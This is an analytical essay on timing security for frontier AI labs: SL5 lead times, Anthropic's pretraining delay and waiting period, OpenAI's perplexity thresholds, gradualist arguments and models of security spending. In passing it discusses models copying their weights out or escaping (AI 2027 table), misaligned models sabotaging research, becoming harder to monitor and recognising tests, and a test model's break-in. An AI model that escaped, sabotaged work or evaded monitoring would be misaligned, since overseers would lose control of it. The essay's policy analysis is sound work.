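Some parts of SL5 are still research problems, so nobody can say how long they will take. Outside data may contain content designed to corrupt or hijack a model, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also do not know whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats hardware-enforced protection for weights as still undeveloped. Starting early gives researchers more time but does not guarantee an answer by 2028.

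The US government has begun its standards work with the computers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers access, management, computation and storage. It leaves buildings, suppliers and personnel to a related initiative, and these areas include most of the items that the task force considers slow. The initiative has at least some material to draw on, since a NIST workshop in July scheduled talks on both the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 work (NIST, 2026).

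### Building the slow parts first and switching on the rest later

The task force wants developers to build the slow parts of SL5 early and keep the ability to switch on full SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Developers would pay for buildings, chips and vetting in advance, but put off the air gap and the restrictions on daily work until they have a model that requires that level of security. Few developers would accept SL5 working conditions years before they are needed.

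Doing the slow work early would make triggers useful again. Suppose SL5 takes 30 months, with 24 for the slow parts and 6 for moving models and staff into the new arrangements. A developer starting from nothing would need a trigger 30 months before its models cross the capability threshold, and no current test can give that much warning. If the developer had already finished the slow parts, it would need only six months' warning, which a reasonable safety margin might provide.

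The six months is a target, not a trial result. A switch would mean moving enormous models, changing how researchers work and removing software that staff rely on, probably while the company is in a race. Staying ready to switch also has running costs, because staff clearances lapse and each new generation of chips needs the same security features as the last. A developer that stopped paying for a year or two might again need several years of lead time.

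The task force is not confident that developers will take this route in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the project, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers on the default path will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reach SL5. In 2025, Thiergart estimated that the work was "probably about three years late". In her informal judgement, most leading companies were by then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

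One way to limit the damage is to build a small secure site first. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites meant to protect models from advanced state attackers. They would run only finished models, behind strict partitions and one-way data links enforced by hardware, and RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technologies. Nevo similarly suggests small pilot facilities that could take in a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Such a site would help protect a finished model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous, but not the training of its successor. It would therefore help much less if a company's models were already carrying out its research.

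### AI 2027 as a worked sequence

The security forecast for AI 2027 describes what happens when a company builds security in response to events. Dean gives OpenBrain, a fictional leading American company, a level of security and a level of AI ability at each date. He measures research ability as a multiplier on the pace of AI research, so 2 means AI has doubled it. He measures hacking ability by the hacking horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a top five-person team, at which the AI succeeds half the time. He also defines the security levels more precisely than RAND does. At weights level 3, for instance, the company has a 95% chance of defeating an SL3 attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months.

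| Date | Research multiplier | Hacking horizon | Weights security | Secrets security | Chance that the model can copy itself out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 10 minutes | 2 | 1 | Under 1% |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 50 minutes | 2 | 2 | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | 3 | 2 | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 4 | 3 | 4% |
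| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 5 | 5 | 30% |

OpenBrain moves to level 4 only because China steals its best model in early 2027. It reaches level 5 at the end of that year, when AI has sped up research a thousandfold and the model has a 30% chance of escaping. Dean forecasts this sequence but does not recommend it. Planning by lead time would mean having level 5 in place when AI speeds up research by a factor of 2 to 5, which happens between December 2026 and April 2027 in this scenario. If the work takes two to three years, it should have started between late 2023 and early 2025. On that schedule, it was at most about a year and a half late in May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that it was three years late.

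The forecast's early security levels look about right. Its level 2 for the end of 2025 is slightly below Thiergart's May 2025 estimate of between SL2 and SL3. Its level 3 by December 2026 is harder to check, because developers do not publish their levels. RAND's timetable is weak evidence against it, since a developer that began the SL3 controls when RAND published them in late August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. However, some developers may already have had many of the controls.

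Dean's forecast for hacking now looks too slow. Dean expected that at the end of 2026 the best models would succeed half the time at jobs that take an expert team five hours, and would pose almost no risk of taking over their own servers. The Hugging Face break-in in July and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in September both suggest that models are stronger than that. Nobody has measured these models on Dean's scale, so the size of the error is unknown. But dangerous hacking ability seems to have arrived while security for model weights was at level 3 at best, and Dean's table pairs level 3 with much weaker models.

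The research multiplier of 2 is as hard to measure as Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of progress. The cyber half of Dean's sequence came early, but it is therefore unclear whether the research half did.

### Whether early spending protects against the right threat

A developer that orders a building in 2026 for a danger it expects in 2028 has to guess what the danger will be. The SL5 draft leaves part of this guess to the developer, because its building rules depend on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, models that act on their own and the theft of research secrets. The draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models, meaning those with aims their developers did not intend.

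Some measures also rest on technical assumptions that may not last. The cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output. Dean expects the leading model's weights to grow to 10 terabytes by April 2027 and then shrink to 5 by December, as research makes models more efficient. Under the same cap, a theft that would take a year in April would take six months in December.

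Thiergart and colleagues reply that defences against hostile states and defences against misaligned models overlap substantially. This is plausible for sealed networks, signed code and limits on outgoing data, which would hinder theft by either. It is less convincing when the company has asked the model to write its research code, because the model could do harm through work it is allowed to do. Thiergart also said in her talk that no containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, though it could buy time.

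If foreign rivals caught up, they would have less reason to steal American weights. Thiergart argued that they would have more reason to sabotage American research, because the side that lost a few weeks at the start of automated research might never recover. Guarded buildings, vetted staff and checked suppliers would help against both theft and sabotage. The objection is therefore strongest against specialised measures such as the data cap, and weaker against the slow, general ones that the task force most wants to start early.

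### Whether isolation would slow research too much

SL5, as the draft describes it, would make AI research unpleasant. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code there must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. Companies that spread training across several data centres might have to stop doing so. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some of them could carry updates between sites on encrypted disks once a day, but they call this speculative. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep running models for users at all.

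The draft proposes limiting the damage by applying the strictest rules only around the weights. Outside the enclaves, but still behind the air gap, models can write and run experiments in confined machines without a full human review of the code. A model inside an enclave could also send out only a high-level research plan for less capable models to carry out. These measures might preserve much of the pace of automated research, but nobody has shown how much.

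Nevo replies more broadly that preparing for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because the government or the companies can develop the tools and leave some of them unused until the need is clear. This addresses the complaint about the years of preparation, except for the money and engineers they require. Isolation would still slow research from the day a company switched to it. A company about to automate its research would face that slowdown when speed mattered most to it, and might well decide to wait another month before switching.

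### Whether SL5 needs government help

Private companies can meet some of the draft's requirements better than others. Their background checks can use only sources legally available to them, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting could ever be sufficient. Government contractors can obtain stronger network encryption and access to trusted chip factories. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force is unsure how much assurance that would provide. In one of Dean's workshop polls, 63% of 27 participants agreed that no company would voluntarily achieve SL5 without legal pressure and government help.

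Nevo thinks companies will also underinvest in security, for two reasons. First, much of the harm falls on others. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, it would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not.

Nevo proposes a programme led from the White House. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would fund safer software and hardware, and the government would share tamper-protection technology it has so far kept to itself. Other agencies would help companies screen staff, perhaps with changes to employment law, for which Nevo sees a precedent in the nuclear industry. Every quarter, government hackers and spies would attack important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state, including previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

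The largest proposal is for full-scale SL5 data centres. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and the small pilot facilities, then build the large sites at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. This order reduces the risk of spending that money on the wrong design, but if each stage waits for the one before, the large sites are unlikely to be ready within Nevo's two to three years. But he argues that each part of the programme is worth doing without the others, so a government could begin staff screening and test attacks while it studied the buildings.

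Government ownership alone would not ensure security. IAPS also favours public funding and an official standard, but notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

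## The view that capability work should wait until security is ready

A security programme that takes three years may not be ready in time for the model it is meant to protect, even if it starts today and goes well. Supporters of pacing would therefore have the developer hold back its next, more capable model until the protection for it works.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up this view in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies could no longer just invest in preventing harm, but also had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. On 30 November he published an account of what Anthropic had done since, along with an outline for a law, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later.

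### How waiting changes the timing problem

A developer that plans by lead time needs to know how likely a model is to reach a capability milestone before each date. This forecast matters much less to a developer that paces its work. That developer does not begin the next training run until it has shown that the safeguards work, so any delay in security also delays the model.

In the earlier example, a 30-month security measure left a model exposed for 6 months if it crossed the threshold in month 24, or 18 months if it crossed in month 12. A developer that waits would hold back the training run until month 30 and lose those 6 or 18 months of research time instead. That is still a large loss, but the developer can recover from a delay and cannot recover stolen weights.

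The developer still has to make the difficult judgements of which training runs are dangerous enough to hold back and when its safeguards are good enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which its author wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks and from progress on safety itself. Restraint is of limited use without risk evaluation, because a developer that can't tell which runs are dangerous would have to hold back all of them. The developer can hire human attackers to test its safeguards, but it can't test them against a model it has not yet trained, so it has to rely partly on forecasts.

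The timing of the wait also matters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data, produces most of the model's underlying ability. A developer that finishes pretraining and then delays release already has weights worth stealing, so a developer that wants to avoid that exposure has to wait before pretraining.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

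In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was unsatisfied with progress by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to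 safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for part of the delay.

A developer can repair software and reassign staff in six weeks, but it can't do much of the slower security work. RAND allows 6 to 12 months for SL3, and parts of SL5 take years. The six-week delay is therefore unlikely to have raised Anthropic's security by a whole level unless most of the work was already done.

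As a separate measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that pushes the frontier forward before letting that model help develop later ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so it gets a two-week head start with the new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Some projects could be classified either way. A better tool for finding errors in research code, for instance, would help both the safety staff and the people building the next model.

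Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, from every frontier developer. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. An agency with that power could insist on evidence that the safeguards work, instead of letting the wait end on schedule whether or not they are ready.

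The wait is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. The others cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company, and the pacing of frontier AI in general. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

### How much a waiting period slows progress

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to produce each new model, and each model does the research for its successor. If no work happens during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12% and a 60-day wait lengthens it by 50%. If AI has sped up research so that the cycle takes only 20 days, the same waits lengthen it by 70% and 300%.

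| Cycle without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 134 days (+12%) | 180 days (+50%) | 210 days (+75%) |
| 20 days | 34 days (+70%) | 80 days (+300%) | 110 days (+450%) |

A wait of w days lengthens a cycle of c days by a fraction w/c, so it has the most effect when research is fastest, as Amodei's comparison with a control rod suggests. With a 60-day wait, even a developer whose models did their research instantly could produce only about six generations a year.

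These figures are upper bounds, because older models keep working during the wait. Suppose the previous model does research at 80% of the new one's speed. In the 120-day cycle, it does 48 days' worth of the new model's work during a 60-day wait. The new model then does the remaining 72 days' worth, so the cycle takes 132 days, 10% longer than without a wait. In the 20-day cycle, the older model can do all the work in 25 days, so the developer has a successor before the wait is over. If this continued, the newest model available for research would fall several generations behind the newest model trained, and the wait would slow progress more, but the limit of six generations a year would no longer hold.

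Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period with a simulation from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The 126-day delay is only about two full waits because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exact numbers depend on one simulation of events that have never happened. The delay would be longer if each model were much better at research than the last.

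### OpenAI's successive thresholds

In their post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with the limit rising as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They want such a limit even for a perfectly aligned system, since people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

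The test for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, which is roughly how well people and their tools can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives developing a successor to this method as an example of what the industry might have to do before going further. He expects the main current ways of auditing a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested, so developers would probably need a new method to pass the test.

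Monitorability helps against a misaligned model, but not against theft of the weights. A developer could monitor everything its model does and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server. OpenAI says security should help determine the limits, but does not include it in the first test. Its proposal therefore needs a second test, for protection against theft, to fully answer when security is ready.

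### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

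and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The table shows his figures as the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

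| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An unnamed model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

The steps look small for such large differences in ability. Pachocki favors the measure because it has remained informative for years, while ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a few generations of models. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI has done. A developer can check it during pretraining and stop at an agreed limit, which isn't possible with a test that requires a finished model. A limit on computing would also allow this, but developers could get around it by using computing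 more efficiently.

Comparing companies is difficult because they use different test texts and their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, so that each model's negative log probabilities add up to 200. If one model divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would give both the same score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests using such a measure. Microsoft's published score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable with OpenAI's, but only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's test data. Any shared test text would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their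 models on it.

Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after pretraining, as Pachocki concedes. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on OpenAI's graph, as thezvi notes, despite being almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later training and longer reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. This is the measure's most serious weakness and the main reason any standard needs the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions but does not specify.

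The lowest possible score is unknown, since some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of a model's avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 17% if it were 0.4. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal steps between thresholds would not mean equal increases in danger.

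A perplexity score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A perplexity limit can make a developer stop and examine the model, but the developer still has to find out whether it can break into networks or help build a weapon.

### Gains for rivals

A developer that waits alone may lose its lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that Google introduced four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says its own September pause hurt its competitive position.

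Both companies reply that the rules should bind everyone. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage, and complains that it must make safety decisions without knowing what other companies are doing. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Until there is one, he relies on what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy safety practices that help a company recruit staff. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low, and that its effort to stay in front pushes others to build superintelligence faster. Amodei partly concedes the second point, saying that being ahead also accelerates the field.

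An American law would not bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They can do this by training on the outputs of American models, adopting proven techniques and stealing secrets or weights. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about delaying releases, though this slows only the public's access to new models, not research.

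If this is right, better security would let a developer slow down and lose less of its lead, because rivals couldn't keep up by stealing its models. A developer that slows down without protecting its weights gives thieves more time to steal a model that is still the best in the world.

### The length of the wait

A fixed waiting period may not match the time the safeguards require. Staff might understand one new model in 10 days and still be puzzled by another after 200. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once. That is a reasonable argument for some wait, but it doesn't explain why 14 days is enough.

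Gould and Bostock compare the proposal with Amodei's own aim. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, but they find that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months. A rough linear extrapolation from their two results suggests that developers would have to wait about six months after each model to gain one year.

Some critics think a year or two is also far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have developers resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei thinks the right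 choices can make the risks very small while development continues.

Their disagreement is mainly about alignment. A four-month delay could also help protect against theft, but only if the developer had already built the slow parts of SL5 and could use the time to switch on the rest. Otherwise, SL5 would still be years away.

### Missing limits and outside checks

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date for one. He does expect new transformative abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time they first use them. His reply, in effect, is that companies first need a measure they can compare and a safeguard they can recognise as sufficient. That is a fair explanation for the missing number, but companies can keep training while they negotiate,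 with no set limit to break.

Anthropic has not solved this problem either. It prefers tests of capability to perplexity, but thezvi complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. Its delay also lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, a standard no one else can apply. Tech Trenches adds that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. False statements there carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not describe its own development or release timelines.

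Outside evaluators could check such claims. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and in November it found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. According to thezvi, however, companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei would require such access by law. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that this moves the problem to the regulator, whom nobody has "aligned" and whose rules the largest companies would help write. Under Amodei's proposals, states could still pass stricter laws and courts could still hold companies liable, so a weak federal regulator would not be the only check.

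## The view that security should grow steadily and not by milestones

If-then rules, early building and pacing all tie a developer's security to abilities that its models do not yet have. Gradualists instead want developers, and everyone else who relies on software, to improve ordinary security every year, because they doubt that any single ability marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

The best-known gradualists are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, perhaps quickly, but they think harm depends mostly on how people use it and what defences are in place.

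### Why gradualists distrust milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They think automation is more likely to take over more of this work gradually than in a single moment of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression, from staff copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents editing entire files. But Anthropic adds that securing AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

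Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the role of defences with phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee by email. A model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email. If this is typical, a threshold based only on a model's capabilities leaves out much of what determines the harm.

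Ordinary security also helps whichever danger arrives first. For example, giving each person or program only the access its task requires, a practice called least privilege, limits what a spy, a careless employee or a misaligned model can do. For governments, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence.

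They also reject planning by estimated probabilities of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base the estimates on. The timing rule needs a different probability, the chance that a model crosses a threshold by a given date. They are less sceptical about that kind of forecast, and in a later reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call technical progress more predictable than its social effects. They plan to turn their agent-testing project, HAL, into an early-warning system that identifies when AI agents have crossed capability thresholds, though it is meant to measure present capabilities and not to predict future ones.

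The case for steady growth is stronger for society than for a developer guarding its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the theft of weights as a shock that society should be able to withstand, and they warn against relying on a few companies to keep powerful AI to themselves. That is a good reason to build defences outside those companies, but a developer can't use it to decide how well to protect its own servers.

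Slow adoption of AI by legitimate institutions may not slow attackers. Hospitals and banks wait to use AI until it is reliable, but criminals can tolerate failure. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attacks can make money at low success rates when each attempt costs almost nothing.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for gradualists because it happened during a test of an unreleased model. In their reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor place the risks of AI at deployment rather than development. They could count giving a model tools and a network connection as deployment, and conclude that test environments need the same care as products. That would be sensible, but slow adoption would then be much less reassuring than it was supposed to be.

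### How much to spend as AI improves

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, works out how much a company should spend on security as the AI it uses gets better. The company is a user of AI, such as a bank or a hospital, and not a developer protecting weights. The spending rule uses four quantities:

- Deployment, α, is how widely the company uses AI.
- Capability, θ, is how productive each unit of deployed AI is.
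- Breach loss, λ, is how severe the damage from a successful attack would be, given how well the company has divided up its data and limited access to it.
- Security spending, d, pays for monitoring, detection and incident response for the AI, on top of the security the company already has.

An attack succeeds with probability α/(α + d) and does λαθ of damage to the company. The damage increases with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems wider access and more authority before their controls catch up.

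One more unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The company should keep spending until the two are equal, which gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1) if λθ is above 1, and d = 0 otherwise.

| Capability × breach loss (λθ) | Best spending per unit of deployment | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss per unit of deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
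| 4 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 33% | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 25% | 4 |

So when λθ is 4, the company should spend as much as it deploys, and when λθ is 9, it should spend twice as much as it deploys. The 100% in the first row applies only to the extra exposure that AI creates, which the company leaves undefended. Expected losses keep rising even when the company spends the optimal amount, because breaches become more damaging faster than they become rarer.

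A company can also respond by using less AI. In Choi's illustrative healthcare case, with a breach loss of 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2. It then rises to about 1.7 at a capability of 5, because the productivity gain outweighs the added risk.

This smooth rule also has a threshold, at λθ = 1. The first unit of security costs as much as any later one and brings a limited benefit, equal to λθ, so it isn't worth buying when λθ is below 1. If security cost d²/2 instead of d, the first small amount would be almost free, every company would buy some, and the threshold would disappear.

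Little changes when a company passes this threshold. At λθ = 1.1, the best spending is only about 5% of deployment. The capability at which a company reaches the threshold also depends on its breach loss. It is 0.5 if the loss is 2, and 2 if the loss is 0.5. This fits the gradualist view fairly well, since no single level of AI capability is the right starting point for every company.

Choi's model fits an AI developer less well. Its loss is proportional to deployment, so an undeployed AI model would need no protection, but a developer's unreleased weights may be its most valuable property. Spending in Choi's model also takes effect at once. Slower work, such as dividing up data and containing intruders, is counted in the size of the breach loss, which years of earlier investment have already set. The rule can therefore be used to decide how much to spend on monitoring and incident response,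 but not when to start measures that take a long time to put in place.

A company that follows the rule also spends too little on security if a breach harms other people. Suppose outsiders lose 1.25 times as much as the company. If λθ is 4 for the company, it is then 9 for society, so at the same deployment the company spends half of what it should.

### When defence makes an attack not worth trying

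*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attackers who, unlike Choi's, react to what the company does. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast it will find flaws (D) and how fast it will repair the system after a break-in (R). The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort to put into trying to find a flaw before the defender does. If the attacker succeeds, the break-in lasts until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/R on average.

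The attacker gives up when

D × R ≥ vr/c,

where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time inside the system, r is how productive its search is, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Finding flaws faster makes the attacker less likely to win the race, and repairing faster makes winning less valuable. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, which uses illustrative numbers, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so D × R has to reach 4. If D and R are both 1, the attacker breaks in half the time. If the defender raises both to 2, the attacker doesn't try.

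Whether deterrence is worth paying for depends on its price. Suppose each unit of time with an intruder inside costs the defender 8. With D and R at 1, the expected loss is 4. If an extra unit of either rate costs 1, the defender should deter the attack, at a total cost of 2. If discovery costs 1.5 a unit and repair costs 2, the best plan is to spend about 1.4 and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in, because full deterrence would cost about 2.0 more and remove an expected loss of only about 1.6. In general, deterrence is the best choice if a unit of discovery costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per unit of time. Very cheap repair can also justify it.

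But once a thief has finished copying a model's weights, repairing the system quickly does not reduce their value to the thief. The developer therefore has to deter theft by finding flaws before the thief does.

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether steady testing and repair can ever remove every weakness. Suppose a system has N weaknesses, and each round of testing has a probability of at least ε of finding any given one. The chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 225 rounds bring this below 1%. The result assumes that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. New abilities can also add weaknesses. For example, models that accept longer inputs have been vulnerable to attacks that would not fit into shorter ones. If new abilities keep adding weaknesses, steady work can eventually repair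 each one and still leave others open at any given time.

### Whether AI can do most of the defending

If AI did most security work, defence would improve with every new model and there would be less need to plan around milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

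Zhuo and colleagues also want defenders to use AI, but for a more pessimistic reason. They expect attackers to run AI agents against thousands of targets at once, a scale that human security teams cannot match. Defenders would therefore need to learn how real attacks will happen by using their own attack agents, confined to closely audited practice networks. They also cite research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders.

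Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives a rough idea of what defenders would need to keep up. If AI doubles the productivity of an attacker's search, the product of discovery and repair (D × R) has to double as well. Each has to rise by about 41% if AI speeds up both equally, but discovery has to double if AI speeds up only discovery. Repair may well be the bottleneck, since a company has to test each fix and customers have to install it. In the example where a unit of discovery costs 1, that price would also have to fall to 0.5 for deterrence to remain the best choice.

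Defenders also need access to the best AI before attackers get it. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), one flaw was 27 years old, and the model turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could strengthen their defences.

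A head start of this kind lasts only while the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole them would have the same tool without Anthropic's restrictions, so a developer can't wait for later models to protect its weights. A developer that lets a model run its defences also has to trust that model, which would have the access of a senior security employee.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing measures

Critics of steady improvement can reply that AI capabilities sometimes jump and that some protections can't be added gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they expect the effects on society to come more slowly.

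Choi's formula gives a rough estimate of what a jump in λθ would cost. Suppose a new model raises λθ from 4 to 9 while a company's spending stays equal to its deployment. Its spending and expected losses would total 5.5 per unit of deployment, compared with 5 if it had adjusted at once and 9 if it had no security for its AI. Falling one step behind therefore costs a company much less if it has invested steadily than if it has waited. This reasoning suits breaches that a company can recover from and average out over many years, but the theft of a frontier model could be a single, permanent loss.

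All-or-nothing measures are a bigger problem for gradualists. A sealed network with one forgotten connection still gives a thief a way out, so most of the benefit may come only when the last piece is in place. Suppose a company with a deployment of 1 and no other AI security can pay 3 for a measure that prevents three-quarters of its losses. The measure is worth buying only once λθ is above 4, and spending then jumps from 0 to 3. The buyer can therefore face a milestone even if AI ability grows smoothly, and has to predict it years ahead if the measure takes that long to build.

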